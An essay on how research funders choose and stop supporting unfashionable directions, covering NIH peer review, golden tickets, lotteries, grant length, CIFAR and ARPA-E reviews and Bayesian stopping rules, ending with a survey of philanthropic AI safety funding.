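*Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) describes how the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, selects applications. Two to five reviewers read an application closely and give it preliminary scores. A committee of about twenty then discusses it, and each member scores it from 1 (the best) to 9. The NIH averages these scores and funds applications in order, starting with the best, until the money runs out. It makes exceptions about 5 percent of the time.

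Suppose four reviewers score two proposals on a scale where 9 is the best.

| Proposal | Scores | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive | 9, 9, 3, 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Safe | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A funder that ranks proposals by average score picks the safe one, even though half the panel thinks the divisive one is outstanding and nobody thinks that of the safe one. The divisive proposal wins if the funder requires only one strong supporter.

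More generally, suppose a fraction p of reviewers give a proposal a high score H and the rest give it a low score L. Its average is L + p(H − L), which beats a rival's average c only if

p > (c − L)/(H − L)

With the scores above, more than two-thirds of the reviewers have to be supporters, but an unfashionable direction by definition has the support of fewer than half. Supporters can't make up the difference with higher scores, because the scale stops at 9.

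A proposal might still get favorable reviewers by chance. The table shows how likely it is to beat a proposal that scores four 7s if the funder picks four reviewers at random. If the funder averages the scores, it needs at least three supporters among the four.

| Share of experts who support it | Ranking by average | One supporter is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 34% |
| 30% | 8% | 76% |
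| 50% | 31% | 94% |

The single-supporter rule greatly increases the chance of funding for any proposal that one expert in ten believes in, and the increase is the same if the proposal is hopeless.

Scientists would give divisive proposals a little more credit than the NIH does. Carson and colleagues asked 313 biomedical researchers to rank real grant abstracts, each with thirty invented review scores. The researchers cared mostly about the average score, but they would accept an average 0.1 points lower if the variance (the mean squared distance from the average) was 1 higher. The divisive proposal in the example has a variance of 9, which at that rate would make up for 0.9 points of its one-point disadvantage. However, the choices were hypothetical, and only about 9 percent of the scientists contacted took part. Applying these preferences to several sets of review scores changed about 5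 percent of funding decisions.

### Do reviewers mark down unusual ideas?

The example assumes that experts disagree about an unusual proposal, but they might agree that it is bad. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested this in a real competition for research ideas on endocrine disease at an American medical school. They received 150 proposals and recruited 142 researchers, who each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them.

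A librarian tagged every proposal with standard medical subject terms. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its term pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. The most novel proposal had a predicted score 2.67 points lower than the least novel, when the average score was 5.7. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of this penalty. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised scores.

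Boudreau and colleagues assigned reviewers at random, but they could not randomize how novel the proposals were. Their estimate of novelty's effect uses the 689 scores for which they could control for the applicant's record and the proposal's subject and format, and they concede that very novel ideas may be worse on average. The random assignment does support their other main result, that reviewers who worked closest to a proposal's subject scored it about a point lower than the most distant ones. Specialists may notice more flaws. This is awkward for a small field, where the only people who fully understand a proposal may also be the ones who score it lowest.

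Scores for the most novel proposals were no more spread out than scores for the others. This weakens the case for a single-supporter rule, because novel ideas did not split reviewers into believers and skeptics as they do in the worked example. But reviewers disagreed a great deal about proposals of all kinds, and differences between proposals explained only 26 percent of the variation in scores. Almost any proposal would therefore probably have a supporter if enough people read it.

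Reviewers also seem to pay more attention to a proposal's risks than to its strengths. In an experiment with mock reviews, *Peer review* (Gallo and Schmaling, 2022) found that risks predicted scores more strongly than strengths did.

An unfashionable proposal need not be novel, however. A proposal in 2004 to train a network with backpropagation would hardly have been novel, because the method had been well known for eighteen years. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) addresses the question more directly. It examines 103,164 periods of NIH funding between 1980 and 2015, about 45 percent of which ended in a renewal. It compares the riskiest tenth with the safest tenth on each of four measures of risk taking.

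| Measure | What counts as risky | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme results | A wide gap between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 points lower |
| Disruption | Later research cites the grant's papers but not the work they built on | 11.1 points lower |
| Change of subject | Combinations of topics new to the researcher | 6.9 points lower |
| Standing apart | Combinations of topics that no comparable NIH grantee had proposed | 4.0 points lower |

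Of these, standing apart is closest to pursuing an unfashionable direction, and it has the smallest penalty. Grants on novel combinations of topics, those that had first appeared anywhere within the previous three years, were renewed more often. That seems to contradict Boudreau and colleagues, but these researchers had already won a grant once, and a combination that has just appeared may be a hot topic, which reviewers can welcome while still disliking unfashionable work.

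Azoulay and Greenblatt describe their results as correlations. They inferred risk from the papers a grant produced, not from the renewal application, and they couldn't see applications that the NIH had never funded. They expect that the penalty for risk would be larger if those applications were included.

Some penalty for risk may be reasonable, since risky projects are by definition more likely to fail. But Azoulay and Greenblatt find that the penalty is larger for new investigators, about whom reviewers know the least and have the most to learn. Among renewed grants, the riskier ones also led to research that patents cited more often, although on one of the four measures this reversed once the researchers controlled for earlier productivity.

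A more recent finding may point the same way. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) reports that reviewers tend to favor grant abstracts written with AI assistance. Qian, one of the researchers, suggests one possible explanation, which is that reviewers may reward incremental, feasible projects that will yield several papers, and chatbots help applicants present their work that way.

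### What review scores can predict

The best evidence for peer review comes from Danielle Li and Leila Agha, who studied more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. After they controlled for each applicant's publications, earlier grants and institution, a score about ten percentile points worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations, 7 percent fewer publications and 22 percent fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1 percent. Reviewers apparently saw something in the proposals that the applicants' résumés didn't show. The drop in most-cited papers is also hard to reconcile with the idea that reviewers miss the most important work.

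*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalyzed the same data, keeping only the 102,740 grants with scores in the top 20 percent because the NIH seldom funds anything below that. Within this group, scores explained about 1 percent of the variation in productivity. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17 percent produced no citations.

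Both analyses can be right, since reviewers can recognize poor proposals and a few exceptional ones without being able to rank the rest. But both analyses cover only funded grants, so they can't show what became of the ideas reviewers rejected.

They also measure success by publications and citations, which can be slow to reflect the value of unusual work. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) tracked citations to 1,056,936 research articles from 2001 and looked for articles that combined existing knowledge in new ways. About 11 percent did, according to a summary republished by the World Economic Forum (2016). The study found that these articles were less likely to be among the most cited in the short term and that recognition came late. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals than expected.

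A panel that relies on an applicant's recent citations will therefore tend to undervalue this kind of work, and comparing the panel's choices with citations a few years later may not reveal the mistake. Li and Agha counted citations up to 2013, so their oldest grants had three decades to gain recognition, but the newest had only about five years.

### Letting one person decide

The best data on how program officers use their freedom to pick grants come from ARPA-E, a US energy research agency modeled on DARPA. Its program directors are technical experts on three-year terms, so they have little reason to build a record of safe choices. They collect outside reviews and applicants' replies to them, then recommend projects to the agency's head, who almost always agrees.

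*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) compares reviewers' scores with directors' choices at ARPA-E, which records both. It covers 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which the directors selected 31 percent. Of 165 finished projects, 55 percent would not have been funded if the agency had selected the same number of proposals in order of average score. If the directors had ignored the scores, the figure would have been closer to 69 percent. The directors evidently took the reviews into account but often overruled them.

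In effect, the directors often followed the single-supporter rule. Each additional point in a proposal's highest score, on a five-point scale, raised its chance of selection by about 16 percentage points, while its lowest score made no clear difference. Among proposals with the same average score, directors also favored those that reviewers had called "creative".

The projects that averaging reviewers' scores would have excluded did about as well as the rest on publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest. However, projects with a low minimum score were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application, so the harshest reviewer may sometimes have been right. Goldstein and Kearney also couldn't observe how the high-scoring proposals that the directors passed over would have done. Even the oldest projects had run for only about six years, too short a time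 to tell whether any would transform energy technology.

Li and Agha's data contain a smaller piece of evidence for discretion. About 1 percent of the grants had scores so poor that NIH officials must have made an exception for them, and these grants produced more citations than expected from their scores. But an official who makes one exception in a hundred can be very selective, and might choose less well if allowed to make many more. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants agencies to give program officers much broader power than these rare exceptions required.

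Discretion allows favoritism, which is hard to separate from knowledge. Boudreau and colleagues describe another study by Li, which found that NIH committees were more likely to fund applicants who cited the committee's own members, but that their decisions on those applications also matched the quality of the research more closely. People who know a field well can tell who is good at it, but they also have friends there. A strict rule against such connections would have stopped Larry Jackel from funding LeCun, his former colleague, even though Jackel was one of the few officials who understood what LeCun's networks could do.

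An officer may also have poor judgment. The foundation officer who phoned Hinton in the 1980s could as easily have called someone equally persuasive whose idea led nowhere. Discretion can also go to people whose aims are not scientific. 27 UNIHTED's *The Quiet Attack On Science*, a 2026 advocacy page, cites a proposed federal regulation as evidence that the US administration wants to replace scientific peer review with political decisions.

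A "golden ticket" spreads this power among the reviewers by letting each guarantee funding for a proposal, whatever the others think of it. Good Science Project's *High-Risk, High-Reward Research* recommends the idea to US agencies, and Carson and colleagues report that some foundations have tried it.

The usual argument for golden tickets is that one hostile reviewer can block a good proposal. Carson and colleagues cite a study in which a single negative review cut an otherwise highly rated proposal's chance of funding from about 55 percent to about 25 percent. In their own experiment, however, low scores hurt a proposal about as much as high scores helped it. Tickets would still help divisive proposals, because those can average too low for funding even when every score counts equally.

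Golden tickets have the same weaknesses as program officers, and a reviewer who serves once may have less of a reputation to protect than a program officer does. An applicant can get funded with just one friend on the panel, or one reviewer who is easily impressed. Giving each reviewer a single ticket limits the damage, because a reviewer who uses it on a friend can't use it on the best idea.

### Drawing lots

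In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. Fang and colleagues favor this approach because reviewers are poor at ranking good applications. They note that New Zealand's Health Research Council already used a lottery for its Explorer Grants. The Swiss National Science Foundation has also tried lotteries. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder, announced a three-year trial, which it hoped would reduce reviewers' biases and fund more innovative work, according to The Scientist.

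How much a lottery helps an unfashionable direction depends on how reviewers choose the finalists. If they choose by average score, a proposal with scores of 9, 9, 3 and 3 may not reach the draw. If they ask only whether the work is competent and plausible, a proposal that passes has the same chance as any other finalist. With 40 finalists and money for 10, that chance is 25 percent, even if most of the panel expects the work to fail.

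A fair lottery keeps applicants from winning through friendship or charm, but it also ignores what reviewers know. Fang and colleagues found that grants in the top 2 percent produced more citations than the rest, so a funder might do better to fund those outright and choose among the others by lottery. A lottery gives applicants less reason to write a careful proposal and more reason to submit several. Lotteries also make it hard to keep a research group together, because a group with a 25 percent chance in each round has only about a 6 percent chance of winning twice in a row.

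Funders could learn more by testing these methods against one another. The Good Science Project suggests choosing at random which proposals go into a lottery, so that an agency can compare the results with those of ordinary review. In a 2023 piece for Brookings, Azoulay proposed four randomized trials of changes to NIH review. Carson and colleagues report that Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan were running an experiment on funding rules with the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Funders would have to wait many years to learn whether a rule meant to find breakthroughs has found any.

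### Judging people instead of proposals

People-based funding, like Canada's Discovery Grants, can support a direction that most experts reject, because a reviewer who thinks neural networks are a dead end can still recognize that Hinton is an excellent scientist.

The main evidence is a 2011 comparison that Azoulay and Greenblatt describe, which found that the Howard Hughes Medical Institute encouraged more risk taking than ordinary NIH grants did. The institute funds selected biomedical researchers instead of specific projects, but its support also differs from an NIH grant in other ways, including its length, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of funding people instead of projects. Azoulay and Greenblatt also cite a survey of scientists funded by the Fast Grants program, in which 78 percent said they would change their research significantly if they didn't have to satisfy funding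 agencies, for example by testing ideas that others thought unlikely to work.

But someone has to decide who is excellent, usually from a publication record, and a researcher whose direction is out of favor will find it harder to build one. Hinton had made his name in the 1980s, when neural networks were coming back into fashion, but a student who took them up in 2000 had no such advantage. Azoulay and Greenblatt's results suggest that eminence already protects people who take risks. The penalty appears to be smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences, though there are too few of them for a precise estimate.

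Eminent people can also be wrong for a long time, and a funder that has agreed not to judge their ideas will find it hard to object. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* describes a program at the other extreme, the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas. It hides applicants' names and first checks whether each idea is risky and scientifically plausible. This gives an unknown student the same chance as a famous professor, but the funder loses whatever it might have learned from the applicant's earlier work.

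A funder can use different methods to choose projects for different parts of its budget. The NIH runs separate competitions for high-risk research, and in 2021 it made 106 awards through them, equal to about 1.4 percent of the number of comparable grants it made that year. If all of those projects had failed, the NIH would have lost less than 2 percent of its spending on such grants. But because there were so few awards, most researchers with an unpopular idea still needed approval from an ordinary panel.

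## How long to fund, and when to stop

A funder that has chosen an unfashionable direction must decide how long to keep paying while the results are poor. Stopping too early may end work that would have succeeded, but never stopping ties up money in directions that lead nowhere. There is a good theoretical case for patience and some evidence that it leads to bolder research, but researchers know much less about when to stop.

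### Rewarding people who try something new

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) models a worker over two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period, the worker can use a conventional method with a known chance of success or a new method with an unknown chance. Economists call the first choice exploitation and the second exploration. The new method looks worse at first, but a single success makes it look better than the conventional one.

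Suppose a researcher has a safe method that succeeds 60 percent of the time. There is a one-in-four chance that a new method is excellent and succeeds 90 percent of the time. Otherwise it succeeds only 10 percent of the time. Its average success rate is therefore

¼ × 0.9 + ¾ × 0.1 = 0.3

or 30 percent, half that of the safe method.

If she tries the new method once and it works, the probability that it is excellent rises from 25 percent to 75 percent. Its expected success rate rises to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so she should keep using it. If it fails, that probability drops below 4 percent, and she should go back to the safe method.

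By running the trial, she gives up 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 expected successes. The trial has a 0.3 chance of leading her to a method that yields 0.1 more expected successes in each later period, so the expected gain is 0.03 per later period. She breaks even after ten later periods, so the trial is worthwhile only if more than ten follow. If each period is a year, a researcher who looks no further than a five-year grant should stay with the safe method.

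This calculation assumes she settles on one method after a single trial. If she keeps watching the new method and drops it once its failures catch up with its successes, six later periods are enough. The wait is also shorter if other people can use what she learns, as Manso points out for teams. If ten researchers share the result, the gain is 0.3 per period, which is enough to make up for the trial's expected loss in the next period. A funder that cares about a whole field may therefore want trials that no researcher would make for her own benefit.

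The funder still has to persuade her to try the new method, and it often can't see which method she is using. The table shows how likely each sequence of results is in this example, for a researcher who always uses the safe method and for one who tries the new method first.

| Results in two periods | Always safe | Tries the new method first |
|---|---|---|
| Success, then success | 36% | 21% |
| Success, then failure | 24% | 9% |
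| Failure, then success | 24% | 42% |
| Failure, then failure | 16% | 28% |

A success followed by a failure is almost three times as likely to come from the researcher who plays safe as from the explorer, so a funder that pays for early success mostly rewards the one who plays safe. A failure followed by a success and two failures in a row are both more likely to come from the explorer. But a researcher who did no work would also fail twice, so the funder can't simply pay for failure.

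According to Manso, the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates early failure and rewards long-run success. A worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails, and even two failures may earn more than an early success followed by a failure. In *Incentives for Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008), a short summary of the work, Manso gives academic tenure as an example of this kind of protection.

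*Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2011) tested the idea in a laboratory, where people ran a simulated lemonade stand. Some received a fixed wage and some a share of all their profits. Others received a share of profits from only the second half of the game, so early losses didn't reduce their pay. According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, people paid only for later profits ended up in the best location 80 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people on a fixed wage and 40 percent for those who shared in all their profits. But the game always had a best location to find, and a research direction may have nothing comparable.

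In Manso's model, a researcher whose trial fails gives up the new method, and the funder tolerates the failure by continuing to support her. The funder has no reason to insist that she continue with a method that didn't work, so the model doesn't justify funding a direction indefinitely. People who argue for patient funding often fail to distinguish patience with a researcher from patience with a direction.

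It is also unclear from the model whether a funder should threaten to cut researchers off. The threat discourages them from doing nothing but pushes them toward the safe method, and either effect can be stronger. Manso does find that exploration requires a long-term commitment and prompt feedback on results. If researchers expect a funder to withdraw after two bad years, they have good reason to choose the safe method from the start.

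### The Howard Hughes comparison

The best-known evidence from real scientists is *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which compared two ways of funding US biomedical research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, appointed investigators for five years and usually renewed them at least once. It tolerated early failure and let them change what they worked on. If it didn't renew someone, it phased the money out over about two years. The NIH reviewed its grantees more often, expected results specified in advance, and was much less forgiving at renewal.

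The study followed 73 scientists the institute appointed in the mid-1990s. It compared them mainly with about 400 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. The groups were not equally strong at the start, because the institute chooses people it expects to do exceptionally well.

To try to correct for this, Azoulay and his co-authors estimated from each scientist's record how likely the institute was to appoint someone with that record, then gave more weight to prizewinners who closely resembled the appointees. They also compared how each group's output changed after the appointment date. If the appointees went from four highly cited papers to seven while similar prizewinners went from four to five, the researchers would credit the institute with two extra papers.

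By this measure, a Hughes appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 percent, and of papers in the most-cited 1 percent by 96 percent. The investigators also published 35 percent more papers that, after adjusting for age, were cited less than their least-cited paper from before the appointment. They were also more likely to change the direction of their research.

Researchers who take more risks should have more failures as well as more successes, so the weak papers support the explanation that the investigators took more risks. If the institute had instead picked scientists who were about to improve, there would be less reason to expect extra failures. But the investigators published more papers of every kind, so some increase in weak ones is unsurprising.

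The weighting also can't account for what a scientist's record doesn't show. The institute's reviewers may have noticed that someone was about to make a discovery, and the estimated effect of the funding would then include the effect of their good judgment. Even if the funding caused the whole effect, the extra time may explain only part of it.

The institute has since lengthened its appointments from five years to seven, on the grounds that stable support lets researchers take more risk.

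### Do longer grants make researchers bolder?

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, examined length separately from everything else. They surveyed 4,175 professors at about 150 American research universities and asked each to imagine receiving a grant. Myers and Tham randomly varied its size from $100,000 to $2 million and its length from two to ten years. Each professor then chose the two most important changes the grant would allow, from a list of five:

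- riskier projects
- faster work
- projects less related to their current work
- larger versions of ongoing projects
- more accurate or reliable work

About 53 percent chose riskier projects. Doubling the length of the grant raised that share by less than one percentage point on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It had a clearer effect on speed, reducing the share who would work faster by about four points.

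The effect of each doubling of a grant's length on risk taking was about seven points larger for tenured professors than for untenured ones. Myers and Tham suggest that untenured professors may face a decision about their jobs within a few years, which a longer grant would not postpone.

In this survey, longer grants encouraged risk only among people who already had security. This weakens the usual case for patient funding, which is that a long grant gives security to people who lack it. Even among people who had security, the effect was small. Myers and Tham calculate that a realistic change of 15 to 30 percent in a grant's size or length would shift professors' choices by only one or two percentage points.

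The professors didn't place much value on extra time either. In a second exercise, each said how large a longer grant would have to be to seem as good as a short grant of a stated size. On average, they would give up about $57,000, or 7 percent of the grant, for one more year. Without the tenth of the sample most willing to trade money for time, the average falls to about $34,000.

A grant's design may affect who applies more than how recipients behave. Myers and Tham's model predicts that researchers will value a grant's length more, relative to its size, when their work is cheap, when they have few other sources of money, and when they dislike risk. The survey answers fit those predictions. Small, long grants might therefore attract people whose directions nobody else would support, which is what a funder of unfashionable work wants. They might also attract cautious people who want a few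 years without pressure.

American funders have rarely made long, small grants. Myers and Tham examined about 222,000 grants that university researchers received between 2000 and 2012, and fewer than 1.5 percent both lasted more than six years and paid less than $1 million. CIFAR's neural computation program came closer, with a few hundred thousand Canadian dollars per member over ten years, although CIFAR promised only five years at a time.

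Only about 3 percent of the professors contacted completed the survey, the grants were imaginary, and respondents may not do what they said they would. The Howard Hughes study observed what scientists published, but it couldn't separate the effect of longer funding from the effects of more money and freedom. Both sets of results could be right if extra years do little on their own but more when combined with a secure job, freedom to change topics and a lenient renewal. The leading members of CIFAR's program were professors in 2004, so they were the kind of people most likely to respond to longer funding.

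### CIFAR's five-year reviews

Farrow (2020), in *CIFAR completes review of four research programs*, describes how CIFAR decides whether to renew a program at the end of each five-year term. Four or five outside experts spend two days with the program, watch part of one of its meetings and question its leaders and members. They review the past five years and a proposal for the next five. They then report on the significance and quality of the research, the leadership, the team, and the potential impact. The board makes the final decision.

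CIFAR closed one program in each of three recent rounds of reviews.

| Decision announced | Programs renewed | Program closed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | Molecular Architecture of Life |
| 2025 | 3 | Quantum Information Science |
| 2026 | 6 | Accelerated Decarbonization |

Three of the fifteen reviews, or 20 percent, ended in closure. If every review carried that risk, a program would have about a 41 percent chance of surviving four in a row, as the neural computation program has. Three rounds are too few to estimate the rate reliably, but the reviews are evidently more than a formality.

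A program's closure doesn't necessarily mean that its research failed. Molecular Architecture of Life, which studied how molecules in a cell interact, lasted only one term. Farrow reports several of its findings but doesn't say why CIFAR ended it. Quantum Information Science began in 2002 and ran for more than twenty years. In March 2026, a year after announcing that program's closure, CIFAR reported that two of its researchers, Gilles Brassard and Charles Bennett, had won the Turing Award for pioneering the field.

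CIFAR says that in its 2025 round it considered, among other things, whether a program still needed its support. If a program doesn't, that is a sensible reason to stop, because other funders will pay for a direction once it becomes fashionable, and the money can do more good elsewhere. But in the same round CIFAR renewed the neural computation program, under its new name, although neural networks had become the basis of a huge industry. The best defense of the renewal is that the program's other aim, understanding how brains learn, still attracts much less commercial money. CIFAR says the new term will concentrate on combining machine learning with neuroscience.

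The most recent closure, of CIFAR's Accelerated Decarbonization program, shows that one good review doesn't protect a program at the next. CIFAR had renewed the program in 2020, when it was called Bio-Inspired Solar Energy. *CIFAR announces research program decisions for 2025-2026* (Do, 2026) credits it with helping to start a company that turns captured carbon dioxide into fuel. The announcement explains the closure only vaguely, saying that CIFAR considers its whole portfolio and how well each program fits its interdisciplinary model. The program has until March 2027 to finish, about a year after the announcement.

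None of the four headings in the experts' reports directly covers whether the direction looks more likely to work than it did five years earlier. A program with eminent members and excellent papers could do well under all four even if its central idea made no progress. The reviewers are also specialists in the program's subject, so when a direction is unfashionable they may share the doubts that kept other funders away, although they have at least spent two days hearing the other side.

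Canadian law requires ISED, the federal department that funds CIFAR, to evaluate that funding every five years. In 2021 the government renewed its support for ten years, including $48 million for CIFAR's core activities. CIFAR also has provincial and private donors, so it doesn't depend entirely on those evaluations. A funder whose only source of money might end in two years would find it harder to promise researchers ten years of support.

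### Ending projects at ARPA-E

ARPA-E, the US energy research agency whose program directors often overrule reviewers' scores, checks on its projects much more often. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), every team reports each quarter, and the program director rates the project green, yellow or red. A green project is on track, a yellow one has missed some milestones but can recover, and a red one has missed a "go/no-go" milestone, which decides whether the project continues. The law that governs ARPA-E requires such milestones.

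About 39 percent of projects received at least one red rating, but a red rating seldom led to closure. A project rated red in one quarter had a 34 percent chance of improving to yellow or green by the next. Closing every project after two consecutive red quarters would have ended some that recovered and ran to the end.

ARPA-E stopped 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6 percent, according to one assessment. Elsewhere, the same assessment puts the number of completed projects at 234, which would make the share nearly 11 percent. Either way, most projects that got into trouble kept their funding, although managers can quickly end one that isn't progressing, according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*.

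Program directors more often change the plan. If a team misses an overly ambitious target, the director may lower, postpone or remove it. If the team meets a target easily, the director may make the next one harder. At least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or deleted. These changes let a team act on what it has learned, but a sympathetic director could also keep lowering targets until a failing project appeared to be on track.

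In *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found from the agency's records that directors changed a project's budget or schedule more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money produced fewer short-term results than others that ended up about the same size. The directors may have correctly identified the weaker projects, or the cuts themselves may have disrupted the work.

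A funder can stop a project only if someone is willing to make that decision. In *Building a Culture of Risk-Taking*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Jennifer Gerbi, ARPA-E's acting director from 2021 to 2023, points out that the researchers who lose their funding may be the program director's former colleagues or future employers. ARPA-E makes the choice easier by letting the program director move the money to more promising projects. This is less of a problem for CIFAR's experts and board, because they don't run the programs they judge. Gerbi also argues that a dead end is useful as long as the team tells others what it found.

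It is harder to tell whether stopping projects early makes ARPA-E more successful. A later National Academies report found that projects ARPA-E funded were much more likely to get patents and further investment than those it rejected, according to Grist. But the agency chose the funded projects and gave them money and advice, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of ending some early.

The method also suits some research better than others. ARPA-E projects usually last three years or less and aim at technology with measurable performance. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues write that the approach works best for research with a practical mission on technologies at the start of an S-curve, where progress is slow before it speeds up. A team can set a target for how much energy a battery will store by next spring, but nobody could have written a useful quarterly milestone for CIFAR's aim of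 understanding how the brain learns.

ARPA-E also ends individual projects rather than whole directions. It funds competing technologies for the same problem, so other attempts continue when one project closes. A funder of an unfashionable direction could do the same, closing weak projects quickly while committing to the direction for much longer.

### How much a barren period can prove

A funder needs to know how much a lack of results should change its mind. Suppose it initially gives a direction a 10 percent chance of being sound, meaning that it would eventually work. Even a sound direction usually produces nothing visible in a given year, so suppose the probability of a year without visible results is 0.90 for a sound direction. For an unsound one, suppose it is 0.98, because a dead end occasionally produces an encouraging result too.

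Bayes' rule gives the probability that the direction is sound after n barren years:

P(sound | n barren years) = p·aⁿ / [p·aⁿ + (1 − p)·bⁿ]

Here p is the starting probability that the direction is sound, a is the chance of a barren year if it is sound, and b is the chance if it isn't. After five barren years, the first term is 0.1 × 0.90⁵ = 0.059 and the second is 0.9 × 0.98⁵ = 0.814, so the probability is 0.059/(0.059 + 0.814), or about 6.8 percent, which is only about three percentage points lower than at the start.

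Now suppose that a sound direction should produce visible results more often, so that its chance of a barren year is 0.60 instead of 0.90. After the same five barren years, the probability that the direction is sound is only about 0.9 percent.

| Barren years | Sound direction is barren in 90% of years | Sound direction is barren in 60% of years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 9.3% | 6.4% |
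| 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 6.8% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 0.08% |

The researchers have produced nothing in either column, but the columns differ in how much a sound direction should have produced by then. Without results, the probability that the direction is sound takes about five years to fall to 1 percent in the right-hand column and about 28 years in the left-hand one, which is longer than most funders would wait or most researchers could continue.

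A funder learns far more from a visible result than from a year without one. In the left-hand case, a sound direction produces a visible result in 10 percent of years and an unsound direction in 2 percent, so a single result in the first year raises the probability that the direction is sound from 10 percent to about 36 percent. CIFAR had such a result, the layer-by-layer training method, two years after its neural computation program began.

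Whether to stop also depends on the funder's alternatives and on how much success would be worth. If the best alternative has a 5 percent chance of being sound, costs the same and would be equally valuable, the funder should keep a direction with a 6.8 percent chance and drop one with a 0.9 percent chance. If success would be worth enough, even a 0.9 percent chance could justify a small program.

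The formula also treats each year as a separate test, which can be badly wrong. If a direction needs a large dataset or a faster computer that doesn't exist yet, it will probably look barren whether it is sound or not. A barren year is then nearly as likely for a sound direction as for an unsound one, so even ten of them are almost no evidence against it. Neural networks were partly in this position before ImageNet.

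### Choosing interim signs before the money is spent

Before committing money, a funder should ask the researchers what results short of a decisive test they would expect if the direction is sound, and by when. It should also ask how often an unsound direction would produce the same results.

Without an answer to that last question, a funder can easily choose a sign that means nothing. Good researchers publish papers whether or not their direction is sound. If papers appear in 90 percent of years in both cases, a year with or without papers doesn't change the probability that the direction is sound. An improvement on a task that rival methods find hard is more useful, because a mistaken approach is less likely to produce it.

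A review rule wrongly closes fewer sound directions when it relies on signs that sound directions show more often. Suppose a funder closes any direction that has shown no such sign after five years. If a sound direction shows no sign in 90 percent of years, the rule wrongly closes 59 percent of sound directions. If the funder finds better signs, which a sound direction fails to show in only 60 percent of years, the rule wrongly closes about 8 percent. In both cases, it correctly closes about 90 percent of unsound directions.

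Signs of progress are easier to choose with hindsight. In 2004 CIFAR could have asked its new program to show within five years that networks with many layers can be trained reliably and can beat the best existing method on some task other than reading digits. The program would have barely passed, because the speech recognition result came in 2009. But CIFAR could just as reasonably have asked for success on photographs, which vision researchers cared about most, and it would then have closed the program three years before the 2012 ImageNet contest.

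A funder can reduce this danger by agreeing on several signs and tying some of them to events instead of dates. For instance, it could ask for a result within two years of a large enough dataset becoming available. Researchers then aren't penalized if the data comes late, but they can't blame missing data forever. Skeptics should help choose the signs, because supporters may propose ones that are too easy to meet, and because skeptics will find it harder to dismiss a result they agreed on beforehand.

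The funder may need to change the list as it learns more, as ARPA-E does with its milestones. It should record the reason for each change at the time, so that later reviewers can tell a real discovery from an excuse.

For some directions, nobody will be able to name a sign, visible within ten years, of whether the work is succeeding. Annual reviews would then mostly measure how well the researchers write reports. A funder can still support the work without such a sign, but it should decide at the start how much it is prepared to lose and pay that amount over a fixed period. If it then stops, it can give the researchers a year or two to finish and move to other work, as CIFAR and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute have done.

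## How alignment research is funded

Philanthropic funders will probably give about $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026, more than three times as much as in 2025. These totals add up the figures in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of eleven funders. Many of the figures are estimates, and the digest counts some money twice when one funder gives to another. Alignment research gets only part of the total, because AI safety also includes policy work, training programs and research on misuse. The total excludes government spending and what AI companies spend on their own alignment teams.

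More than half of the expected money comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving.

### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The funder expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million.

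Coefficient Giving's grantmakers have about as much freedom as ARPA-E's program directors. A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, so an unpopular proposal needs two supporters rather than a good average score. But the two are colleagues, who may well trust the same outside advisers. The grantmakers find most grantees through their own research rather than through applications. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a training placement with the team, lists pitching neglected work to potential grantees as one of the tasks. There are also open calls. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months for anything from access to AI models to starting a new organization.

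The largest grants go to whole organizations and run for two or three years. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users, received more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, received $68 million over three years, more than double the support it received over the previous four. Decisions are fast. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from its first discussion with the founder to approve $10 million for an institute that would bring top mathematicians into AI safety.

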